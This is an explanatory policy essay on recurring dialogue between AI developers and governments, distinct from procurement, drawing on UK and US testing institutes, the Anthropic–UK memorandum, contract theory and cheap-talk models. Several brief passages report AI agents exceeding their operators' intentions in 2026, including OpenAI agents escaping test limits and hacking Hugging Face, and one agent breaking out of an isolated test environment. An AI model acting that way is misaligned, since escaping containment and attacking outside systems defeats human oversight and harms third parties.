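# Strategic dialogue between AI companies and governments beyond procurement

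## What strategic dialogue is and how it differs from a purchase

Governments buy software from AI companies, regulate them, and compete with one another to host their offices and data centres. Outside any sale, officials and company staff also discuss questions such as how capable the next models will be, who should test them for dangerous abilities, and how much electricity the data centres will need. Strategic dialogue is repeated discussion of shared long-term questions like these between a government and AI developers or investors, in which the government buys nothing.

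Developers and governments each have knowledge that the other cannot easily get. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, while a government holds secret knowledge about weapons and hostile states that some model tests require. The UK government made this point when it set up its testing institute, arguing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security. Buying chatbot licences would not bring the two kinds of knowledge together.

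### Who takes part

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their investors include venture funds, large cloud companies and some states. These investors pay for chips and data centres years before the spending earns anything back, so they also influence how fast the field moves.

The government side of strategic dialogue includes several bodies with different aims and roles. Ministries want growth and cheaper public services. Security agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, want to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Standards bodies write the technical documents that firms and their customers use to judge whether a system is secure. Since 2023, a few governments have also had testing institutes, whose staff examine AI models directly.

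The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before release. The leaders it lists include a former head of governance at OpenAI and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In a written answer on 3 December 2026, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs that the institute keeps strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and still tests the most capable models before deployment.

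The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements under which CAISI would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the government to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The centre's job is much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, responsible for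 making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for dangers such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. But in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Developers also have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Frontier Model Forum records show that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The founders' mandate also extends to government and civil society, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, but only member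 firms signed the 2025 agreement. Their exchanges are talks among competitors, which become strategic dialogue when a government joins.

### Three conditions

Companies and ministries use the word "partnership" for nearly everything. Anthropic's *Partnerships* includes news of an October 2026 deal that gives US government bodies a 40% discount on Claude, the company's AI model, and of a pledge of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. The discount is part of a sale and the pledge is a gift, so neither is itself a dialogue, even if discussions took place around them.

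Strategic dialogue is a recurring exchange between AI companies and governments in which information passes both ways. It concerns future questions in which both sides have a stake, and neither side is delivering a product to the other.

Strategic dialogue should recur because the answers go out of date. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that, in UK AISI tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. At that rate, the tasks become about five times as long in a year. A minister whose only briefing was last December, however good it was, is now working from a picture of much weaker systems.

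The two-way condition excludes sales presentations and inspections, where information flows only from the company. UK AISI's work with developers meets the condition because the institute sees how companies develop their models and the companies receive its findings. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, test results feed into "day-to-day engagement" with AI companies and help them decide how to deploy a model. The exchange need not be equal, since a company will usually know more about its own model than an outsider with a few weeks' access.

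A practical way to tell whether a subject calls for strategic dialogue or a purchase is to ask whether anyone could write an acceptance test for it. A buyer of software licences can check on delivery whether they work, but no buyer can test "a secure supply chain for advanced AI" that way and return it if it is faulty. The two parties have to keep working on it together, and each needs to know the other's plans to make its own.

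### The comparison with a contract

A strategic dialogue has almost none of the features that a contract notice records for an ordinary purchase. In January 2026, for example, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the government's main website, GOV.UK, bought licences for AI coding software. The notice on Contracts Finder (2026), the government's register of contracts, gives a value of £700,000, start and end dates of 7 January and 7 July, and the procedure by which GDS chose the supplier.

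| | Strategic dialogue | Procurement contract |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A shared future question, such as how to test models for cyberattack skills | A defined product or service, such as software licences |
| Duration | Open-ended; it lasts while both sides find it useful | Fixed dates, sometimes with an option to extend |
| Who may take part | Those whom the government invites or agrees to see | Suppliers that meet stated conditions, which the buyer may draw narrowly |
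| Legal force | Usually none, even with a signed memorandum | Enforceable in court |
| Remedy for breach | Complain, stop talking, or legislate | Damages, withheld payment or termination |
| Information exchanged | Unreleased capabilities, weaknesses, threats, plans | Requirements, prices, performance |
| Public disclosure | Largely at the parties' discretion | Public notices; in the UK, for contracts above £12,000 |

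The last row is a problem for accountability. Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, explained in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026) that the state publishes its contracts above £12,000 and, under current procurement law, names the winning supplier. A citizen can therefore look up a modest software order, but no comparable register records what a developer told a minister about next year's models, even though that information matters much more.

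Deciding who may take part is nearly as awkward. The Australian government invites "leading" AI and technology companies to discuss collaborative arrangements with it. It says these arrangements are not legally binding, involve no financial commitments or procurement preferences, and are a matter of "signalling intent". Small firms have no obvious way to join. Officials can defend this restriction because only a few companies train frontier models, and governments need to know those companies' plans. But it still gives those companies a chance to be heard that their competitors lack.

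The two columns separate dialogue from purchasing more sharply than happens in practice. Parties to long and complex contracts also rely on trust and unwritten understandings, which economists study as relational contracts. And a strategic question can arise during a purchase, as it did when Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over permitted uses of Claude.

### Lobbying, consultation, regulation and "competitive dialogue"

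A lobbyist wants a particular decision, such as a tax relief, a weaker clause in a bill or a permit. The lobbyist and the official may both share information, but it serves that request. In strategic dialogue, the parties are supposed to be finding something out. But the same people may do both, sometimes in one meeting. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British Prime Minister, chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research. In 2026 he took what Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called a global lobbying role with Anthropic, and he intended to keep the ARIA post. In her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. An official who meets someone in that position can't easily tell whether the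 conversation is lobbying or strategic dialogue.

Formal consultation has a fixed question and a closing date, and anyone may answer. CAISI ran one in early 2026. According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), it asked how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, with responses due by 9 March. Consultation is fairer than dialogue in that nobody needs an invitation, but it allows less exchange, because respondents send in a document and may never hear what officials made of it. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported that, a month after the request opened, the same centre began an initiative to help industry develop standards for agents. Such standards work is much closer to dialogue, because drafts pass back and forth for years.

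Dialogue is voluntary, unlike regulation, so a company can leave. This makes dialogue easy to start but fragile when the parties disagree, and it raises the suspicion that companies take part to delay regulation. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, Onwurah also asked whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering legal duties.

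"Competitive dialogue", despite its name, is a purchasing procedure rather than a form of strategic dialogue. It exists in European Union procurement law for public buyers that know what they need but cannot yet specify the solution. The buyer shortlists bidders, discusses possible solutions with each of them, perhaps over many rounds, then closes the talks, invites final tenders and awards a contract. The talks recur and run both ways, but they concern something to be delivered and end in a sale. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 replaced this procedure with another purchasing method, the "competitive flexible procedure", which lets the buyer design the stages.

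### Hard cases

When a company gives a ministry its software free for a year, the arrangement should still count as a purchase. It has a supplier, a product and an end date, and staff who have built their work around the product for a year will find it hard to remove. The British government has been inconsistent about whether such free arrangements need a tender. In July 2025 it made an agreement with Google Cloud to train civil servants and roll out Google's services. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes a government source who told *The Guardian* that the opportunity "was not put out to public tender, as no money was changing hands". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took the better approach in August, when it opened a tender for a contract worth £0.

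A single dinner between a chief executive and a minister is not strategic dialogue, because it does not recur. Quarterly dinners would meet all three conditions if the executive described what the next models will do and the minister explained what worries the security services. If the executive then asked over coffee for faster planning permission for a data centre, that part of the conversation would be lobbying. The definition therefore applies to each conversation rather than to the whole occasion, and nobody outside the room can apply it if nobody takes notes.

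Compulsory incident reports are easier to classify. They are regulation, because the law obliges a company to tell a regulator that something has gone wrong, and information flows only one way. But a report can start a dialogue. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all reported cases in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, in one case by breaking out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Narayan told Parliament that the government would use the lessons to develop its cyber-security framework. If officials and developers now meet regularly to discuss these reports and work out which controls would hold against the next generation of agents, those meetings count as strategic dialogue.

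A state shareholding is the hardest case for this definition. Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic firms such as Isomorphic Labs, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. Buying shares is a transaction, but the talks that follow may meet all three conditions for dialogue, since a large shareholder hears about plans repeatedly, gives its own views, and cares about the long run. However, the state also gains when the company does well, so it may want to hear that a product is safe. It seems best to count such talks as dialogue while noting the stake.

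### A worked example: Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant

On 13 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of DSIT, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), a statement of shared intentions. They agreed to explore AI tools for online public services, continue joint research with UK AISI on models' capabilities and security risks, and look at other subjects such as the supply chain for advanced AI. They described the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding, and said it did not prejudice future procurement decisions.

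Forty days later, DSIT told companies what it might buy. Its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) set out a plan to "Scan, Pilot, Scale". In the Scan phase, which was finished or nearly finished, officials used "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" to learn what AI agents could do and might later do. A pilot would follow in 2025/26 and, if it worked, a national service in 2026/27. Officials encouraged companies with their own large language models to come forward. They told consultancies and integration firms that this early round was not for them unless they joined another bidder.

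DSIT published the tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), on 18 August and closed it on 12 September. The department wanted an assistant to guide people through major life events, beginning with finding work. The contract was worth £0 and would run for one year from October, with a possible extension to April 2027. DSIT had described the project in March as one of the first uses of the competitive flexible procedure, but in August it ran a "below threshold" open competition, a lighter route for low-value contracts. The trade body techUK told its members in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) that the winner would work unpaid for twelve months with a "clear pathway to production deployment", that unpaid work limited who could take part, and that paid contracts for supporting work were likely to follow.

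DSIT announced in January 2026 that it had chosen Anthropic, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). Anthropic promised to place engineers alongside GDS staff so that the government could later maintain the system itself.

The assistant is a purchase, even at a price of zero, because it has a specification, a competition, a supplier and an end date. The research with UK AISI is dialogue because it recurs, both sides learn from it, and it concerns future models as well as existing ones. Any continuing talks on the supply chain would also be dialogue. The Scan phase is hard to classify. Officials and vendors exchanged views on where the technology was going, as they would in a dialogue, but the department then used what it had learned to design a tender for the same kind of vendor.

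Critics object to this move from agreement to product. Kirkwood argues that voluntary agreements with large American companies, made with little openness about how the government chose them, embed those companies' products in public infrastructure and lock the state in. In Kirkwood's view, this strengthens the companies' market power and may put them beyond the reach of regulators. Martha Dark, executive director of the campaign group Foxglove, called the government "credulous" about the industry's sales pitch. Anthropic's own account does little to rebut the criticism, because it describes the same sequence. The company wrote that the assistant "builds on" the MoU and was one of the first major outcomes of the work that followed it.

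An MoU can't have decided the result alone, because OpenAI had also signed one in July 2025, before the tender opened. GDS also doesn't appear to be locked in to one supplier so far. Its developers first tested OpenAI's models for GOV.UK Chat, a separate tool that GDS builds in-house, and then moved to Claude. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), listed performance, security, data protection and cost among the reasons for such choices. GDS can presumably change supplier again, though swapping a chatbot's model is easier than replacing an agent that another company's engineers helped to build.

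The worry about the field of bidders is better founded. To lead the pilot, a company needed, in practice, its own frontier model or a partner that had one, and enough money to work for a year without pay. Those are the companies that governments invite to sign MoUs, so the dialogue and the tender favoured the same few firms without anyone having to rig either. Publishing the list of bidders and their scores would help show how much competition was left.

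In the spring of 2026 it was still unclear whether the free pilot would lead to a paid service. In a second written answer on 16 March, Murray told MPs that the pilot would end soon and that GDS would then evaluate it, including its accuracy (*Government Departments*, 2026, on Parallel Parliament). Some paid work related to the pilot had already begun. A Contracts Finder notice (2026) records a £99,000 contract, running from January to March, for cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative".

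In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, UK AISI and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, while GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, objects that the minister for AI now answers to two departments, neither of which contains GDS, and that coordination will suffer. Dunlop is probably right about coordination. But the split also puts the officials who test Anthropic's models and discuss its plans in a different department from those who would decide whether to buy its assistant, which is a merit a critic of the MoUs might welcome.

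## What theory and other industries suggest

The memorandum between Anthropic and the British government did not bind either side, but both acted on it. Economists know such arrangements well, because companies also rely on promises that no court would enforce and on advice from people with something to gain. Very little of this work is about AI, but it gives reasons to expect some exchanges between governments and developers to last, and others to collapse or convey almost no information. Experience in other industries provides a rough check on these expectations.

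### Why nobody can write the full contract

An incomplete contract leaves open what the parties must do in some situations that matter to them. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, started from the observation that it is often impracticable to list every relevant contingency in advance. AI makes this harder than usual. If a government wanted a three-year contract requiring a developer to report any model that could do serious damage in a cyberattack, the drafters would have to define the damage and choose the test for models that nobody had yet seen. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow almost 150-fold over the contract.

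A review clause can fix less than one might hope. Moore and Hart studied contracts with a built-in mechanism for revising the terms, and found that the parties' freedom to negotiate a new contract at any time severely limits which revisions will last. For example, a clause might impose an expensive delay whenever a model passes some threshold. If the developer and the ministry would both rather have the model without waiting when that happens, they will agree to drop the delay, and both can foresee this when they sign.

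Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected that the cost of describing the future need not prevent an optimal contract. The parties need only assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses, without having to describe the events that would cause them. This is a fair point about office software, where a buyer may know roughly what a good or bad outcome is worth without knowing what will go wrong.

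This argument is less convincing for frontier AI. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, points out that economists disagree about why contracts are incomplete, and that one school attributes it to Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to outcomes. A minister has no run of similar cases from which to estimate the probability that next year's best model will help somebody build a weapon, so Maskin and Tirole's condition fails where a government would most like to have a contract.

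Klein adds that Hart later offered a different explanation, based on "reference points". In this explanation, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to, and a party that gets less than it expected does the minimum in return. This is a reason to worry about vague memoranda, because a developer may read "explore opportunities" as a promise of business while officials read it as a promise to talk, and each may feel let down.

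In *Government AI adoption*, van Lier (2025) concludes that highly specified contracts for AI "create an illusion of accountability", because they try to fix in advance what nobody can know. Oxford's Government Outcomes Lab, where van Lier works, is developing "formal-relational" contracts, which are legally binding but focus on how the parties will make decisions and learn together. The idea is sensible, though van Lier reports no results from AI contracts and concedes that public buyers know far less than their suppliers. These contracts also bring some of the habits of dialogue into a purchase, but they don't help when the government isn't buying anything.

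### Promises without a court

When a formal contract won't work, parties can rely on a relational contract. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, define these as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". They are common even alongside detailed formal contracts. General Motors and its main trade union had a 1,700-page contract and still relied on informal agreements to cover its gaps. The main advantage of relational contracts is that the parties can act on things that both can see but neither could prove to a judge. For example, a testing institute knows whether a developer's engineers helped or obstructed an evaluation, but it would struggle to win a lawsuit about it.

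The disadvantage is that each party keeps its word only while doing so pays. Let G be what a party gains, once, by breaking its promise. Let V be what the relationship is worth to that party in each later period, over and above what it would have without the relationship. And let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now, so that someone with a d of 0.9 would as soon have 90p today as £1 next period. A party that keeps its promise can look forward to V next period, V in the period after that, and so on. Today that stream is worth dV + d²V + d³V + …, which adds up to V × d/(1 − d). The promise therefore holds as long as

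G ≤ V × d/(1 − d).

Baker and colleagues write the condition with an interest rate r, and their multiplier 1/r equals d/(1 − d).

Suppose a developer has promised a testing institute a month with each new model before release. Breaking the promise once, to beat a rival to market, would gain the developer 3. Keeping it preserves good relations with the government, which bring the developer 1 in every later period. If the developer values each period at d times the one before, those later gains are worth d/(1 − d) to it now. It keeps the promise if they are worth at least 3, so d must be at least 0.75. A developer with a d of 0.9 values them at 9 and keeps its promise.

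The model can also account for elections. Baker and colleagues note that a relationship that lasts forever in the model can also represent one that ends at a random date. If there is a 20% chance each period that a new government will end the arrangement, the developer can count on only 80% of next period's benefit, and its d falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The future is then worth about 2.6, which is less than 3, so the developer releases early even though nobody has become less honest. With these numbers, the promise survives only if the risk of a break in each period is below one in six.

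A government can therefore make developers' promises more reliable by making the institutions they deal with more durable. When Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and kept testing models, so a developer that had dealt with it in June could expect to deal with it in August. The American centre has a new name and no permanent leader, which gives developers less reason to expect a lasting relationship.

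The gain from breaking a promise also grows as models become more valuable, because a month's lead over a competitor is worth more. A developer with a d of 0.9 and a V of 1 will break its promise once G passes 9. A company's good record with weak models is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave with a much stronger one.

Strategic dialogue is more fragile than the relationships Baker and colleagues modelled, because neither party pays the other. In their model, a fixed payment can move benefits from one party to the other, so a promise holds whenever the relationship's total value exceeds the parties' combined temptation to cheat. Suppose the government gains 5 per period from early access and the developer only 0.2. With a d of 0.9, the relationship is worth almost 47 to both together, far more than the 3 the developer could gain by cheating. But the developer's own share is worth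 only 1.8, so it cheats. To prevent this, the government has to offer something else the developer values. It could properly offer intelligence about hackers who want to steal the developer's models, but not easier planning permission for its data centres.

What each side can fall back on after a breach matters just as much. Baker and colleagues show that a tolerable fallback can make a better informal arrangement impossible, because neither side loses much by breaking it. A developer that could go on releasing models as it pleases after a breach has much less to lose than one that would face a strict law. A credible threat to legislate therefore supports voluntary dialogue, and a government that rules out regulation to keep the conversation friendly may weaken the promises developers make to it.

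Their model also assumes that the injured party will never again enter an informal agreement with the party that broke its word. A ministry can do that to a caterer, but it can hardly refuse for ever to talk to one of the few companies that train frontier models, and those companies know this.

Even so, informal relationships help the parties adapt to events as they happen, which no fixed rule can do. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy emphasise this benefit in *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002), whereas earlier work had concentrated on investment and effort. It is probably the main attraction for a government that does not yet know what it will want to ask about next year's models.

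### How much an interested party's word can convey

Regular dialogue can still be uninformative. A developer that describes its unreleased model to a minister usually knows more than the minister does and wants a particular response. Economists call such communication "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much of it a sensible listener should believe.

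Let s be how safe a new model is, from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows s. The government decides how much freedom to allow the model, also from 0 to 1, and wants that freedom to equal s. The developer wants slightly more, s + b, where b is its bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the freedom allowed and the freedom it wanted.

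Developers cannot credibly report exact ratings here. With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose model rates 0.60 wants a freedom level of 0.65, so it would report 0.65 if officials believed its reports. Officials would learn to discount the numbers, developers would inflate them further to compensate, and the numbers would soon be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer can credibly say no more than which of several broad categories its model falls into.

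The boundaries of those categories are set so that a developer whose model lies exactly on one is equally willing to name the category on either side. Otherwise, developers with models near the boundary would name the more favourable category. The government responds to each category by allowing the freedom suited to its midpoint, so the developer's ideal at the boundary must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower category has width w and the upper has width w′, the halfway point is (w′ − w)/4 above the boundary. The developer's ideal is b above the boundary, so w′ = w + 4b, which means each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

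With a bias of 0.05, each category is 0.2 wider than the last. Three fit between 0 and 1 if the lowest is about 0.13 wide, which puts the cut points near 0.13 and 0.47. Four do not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. The three categories could be called "unsafe", "doubtful" and "safe". An official learns much more from hearing "unsafe", which places the model in the bottom 13% of the scale, than from hearing "safe", which covers more than half of the scale, from mediocre models to excellent ones.

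The same calculation for larger biases shows how quickly talk loses its value as the bias grows. In the last column, uncertainty is the variance of s, a standard measure of how far the true value may be from the government's best guess.

| Developer's bias | Credible categories | Cut points | Government's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
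| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

The top row is encouraging for industry briefings, because a developer that wants nearly what the government wants can remove most of the uncertainty with three words. But these are the best outcomes the model allows. Dean (2017) explains in *Cheap Talk* that there is always another equilibrium, in which the speaker chooses words at random and the listener ignores them. Two parties who expect nothing from each other can stay in that equilibrium indefinitely.

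In Dean's own worked example, the speaker wants less than the listener does, so the bias runs the other way and the narrow and wide categories swap. A developer might be in that position if it wanted strict rules that would hold back its rivals, or wanted investors to hear how powerful its models were. It would then exaggerate the danger, and "unsafe" would become the vague word. An official has to know what the developer wants before deciding which of its statements to take seriously.

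When interests coincide, cheap talk works very well. Dean imagines villagers who each know privately what they would give up by hunting for a day, and who catch something only if everybody hunts. Without talking first, nobody hunts. If they first announce "yes" or "no", those who would give up less than the catch is worth to them say yes, and they all hunt if everyone says yes. Nobody gains by lying. Developers and governments have similarly aligned interests on some questions, such as agreeing on a common format for reporting attacks. Rival companies' interests conflict when they promise to hold back a dangerous model, because a company that says yes and then releases its own model gains from the others' restraint.

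Sobel and Crawford's model allows one message, in one direction, about one quantity. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews what happens when theorists relax these limits, and several of the results favour dialogue. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that several rounds of two-way talk can almost always leave both sides better off than a single report. In their construction, a preliminary meeting succeeds or fails by a sort of lottery, and the speaker gives further details only after a success. The speaker dislikes that risk and so reveals more at the start. Ministries don't run meetings this way, so the result shows that repeated exchange can help, but not that any particular series of meetings will.

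Other results bear more directly on what officials could do. If lying hurts the speaker, or the speaker cares enough about seeming honest, the speaker will reveal everything under some conditions. A developer that expects to brief the same institute on its next five models has some reason to care about seeming honest. Maria Goltsman and colleagues found that listeners also do better if they can commit to letting an arbitrator decide based on what the speaker reports. A government comes close to this when it settles in advance how it will respond to news of a dangerous capability. A developer that has no idea whether candour will bring help or a ban has good reason to stay vague.

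### When silence becomes bad news

Communication works differently when claims can be verified. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which a company may withhold information but cannot lie, because others can check what it discloses.

In a hypothetical case on the same scale from 0 to 1, every developer has a test result that it can show or hide. If all of them hid their results, the government would assume the average, 0.5. A developer with a result of 0.8 would do better to show it, and so would every other developer above 0.5. The government would then know that the silent developers were between 0 and 0.5, and would estimate their results at 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 would now do better to show their results too, which would lower the estimate for the rest to 0.125. This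 would continue until the government took silence to mean the worst possible result. Theorists call this unravelling, and it does not require a law that compels disclosure.

Unravelling depends on the government knowing that there is a result to disclose. Suppose that only half of the developers have run the test and that officials cannot tell which half. Unravelling then stops early. Developers with results below about 0.41 stay silent, and because officials cannot distinguish them from developers that never ran the test, a sensible government rates every silent developer's model at about 0.41, even one that scored 0.05. If 90% of developers have run the test, the figure falls to 0.24. A government therefore benefits from knowing that a test took place, even before it learns the result, and it has this knowledge automatically when a public body does the pre-release testing.

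Other assumptions of the theory fail too. Disclosure can do harm, as a full account of how a model helps to make a pathogen would, so a developer may have a good reason to withhold information. The theory also requires a sceptical listener, because developers are under no pressure to disclose if a minister assumes that their silence means nothing is wrong.

Both theories also assume that the developer knows how safe its model is. OpenAI can hardly have known in advance that its agents would get out of their test limits in July 2026. If the developer doesn't know either, it can honestly tell the government only that, and the two sides first have to find out how safe the model is.

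### What happened when a government consulted firms

The best experimental evidence that consultation changes what companies do comes from chemical safety regulation in Vietnam. For *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which has close ties to the state, while the labour ministry was drafting a rule to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. The ministry had reason to look for new methods because it estimated that fewer than 10% of firms complied with worker-safety rules, according to *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

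Malesky and Taussig began with 18,701 firms on a tax register. Most were defunct or did not use chemicals, and 1,200 of the remaining 2,635 agreed to take part. Between October 2014 and January 2015, they assigned these firms at random to three groups. A control group of 388 saw a video about the chamber's general work on regulation. A second group of 295 received the draft rule, a list of its 11 most demanding clauses and a video explaining them. The third group, of 517, received all of that and were also asked what they thought of each clause. About 13 months later, the chamber offered every firm a free visit from a chemical-safety auditor who knew nothing about the experiment's design. By then, 830 firms were still taking part.

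The researchers first asked firms whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4% among the consulted firms and from 52.4% to 69.2% among the others, so consultation accounts for only about 7 points of the increase. Consulted firms were also 9.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to let the auditor onto the factory floor. The control group complied with about 35% of the relevant clauses, and the consulted firms' rate was 5.5 points higher. Firms that got the information without the questions did no better than the control group on access or compliance.

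The firms' comments seem to have mattered very little. Only 28% of the consulted firms made comments that officials could have used, and comments led directly to just three changes in the rule. When Malesky and Taussig excluded the firms with useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups, the effects became larger. J-PAL's summary is misleading because it credits the improvement to firms that "gave feedback" or "actively participate", when the improvement came from firms being asked to comment.

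The result on compliance is weaker than the result on access. Of the 830 firms, 38% refused to let the auditor in, and the main analysis counts them as complying with no clauses. The effect remains statistically significant as long as these firms complied with fewer than about 32% of the clauses on average. The firms that let the auditor in complied with 61%. A rate below 32% is plausible for firms with something to hide, but their actual compliance is unknown. In the districts where almost every firm let the auditor in, the estimate was about the same size, but with only 207 firms it could have been due to chance.

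The experiment does not support private meetings with a few large companies. Malesky and Taussig set up their broad consultation as an alternative to the back-room connections through which big Vietnamese firms already shaped policy, and the effect was strongest among small and medium-sized firms that officials had usually ignored. They also warn that participation can raise compliance by weakening the law, which is a form of regulatory capture. That risk was slight when hundreds of small firms commented separately on details such as where to put a wash basin, but it is much greater when the firms consulted are the only ones the rule covers.

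### A sharing programme that emptied

The closest precedent for exchanging warnings about AI is in cybersecurity. Under a 2015 law, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary system through which companies and public bodies send one another machine-readable technical signs of an attack. On paper, it meets the main conditions for strategic dialogue because it is continuous, runs both ways and involves no sale. However, it deals more with current attacks than with long-term questions.

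The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* gives the main findings of a September 2024 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The number of participants in the system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. Most of the loss in volume came from a single federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. CISA could not say what the system cost and had no strategy for recruiting contributors. It paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organisation learned of the system only through its own research.

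DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) updated the figures a year later.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 depended largely on one cybersecurity platform, which joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the material in the system's public collection and 83% in its federal collection. If that company leaves, the system will be roughly where it was in 2022. The table also shows why such programmes should not be judged by volume alone. By that measure, 2024 was nearly as good as 2020, when almost three times as many organisations were taking part.

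The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those interviewed called the system useful and effective. Participants who reply about a free service are probably the ones who like it, so their answers are weak evidence that the indicators were useful to the rest. CISA officials said the system cost about $1 million a month to run. They expected companies to share less if the 2015 law expired, as it was due to do on 30 September 2025.

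The theory of relational contracts partly explains the decline. Any participant can draw on the public collection, however little it contributes, so a company loses very little by keeping its discoveries to itself. Participation also declined because CISA stopped asking people to join, reorganised its offices and never launched the online marketplace it had planned. Participants in another of its partnerships with industry complained that it was slow to act on their tips and had too few technical experts. An AI company that reports a worrying capability to a government and hears nothing for six months may well conclude that reporting isn't worthwhile, however good the memorandum was.

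### What changes with so few developers

The American system once had hundreds of member organisations, yet it lost about nine-tenths of what they shared when one agency left. A government that talks to frontier developers depends this heavily on single participants from the first day. If one of five companies leaves, the government loses sight of a fifth of the field, possibly the most important fifth. Each developer therefore has bargaining power that no Vietnamese chemical firm ever had, and a government's threat to end the talks is hard to believe.

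Officials can verify companies' claims more easily when there are only a few companies. If four comparable companies have shown their results on a test and a fifth has not, officials notice and can ask why. They can also ask rivals the same question, and each has a strong incentive to point out the others' exaggerations. But rivals cannot correct a bias they share. If all five want more freedom than the government would like to give, officials may not get a franker account from briefings with all five than from a briefing with one.

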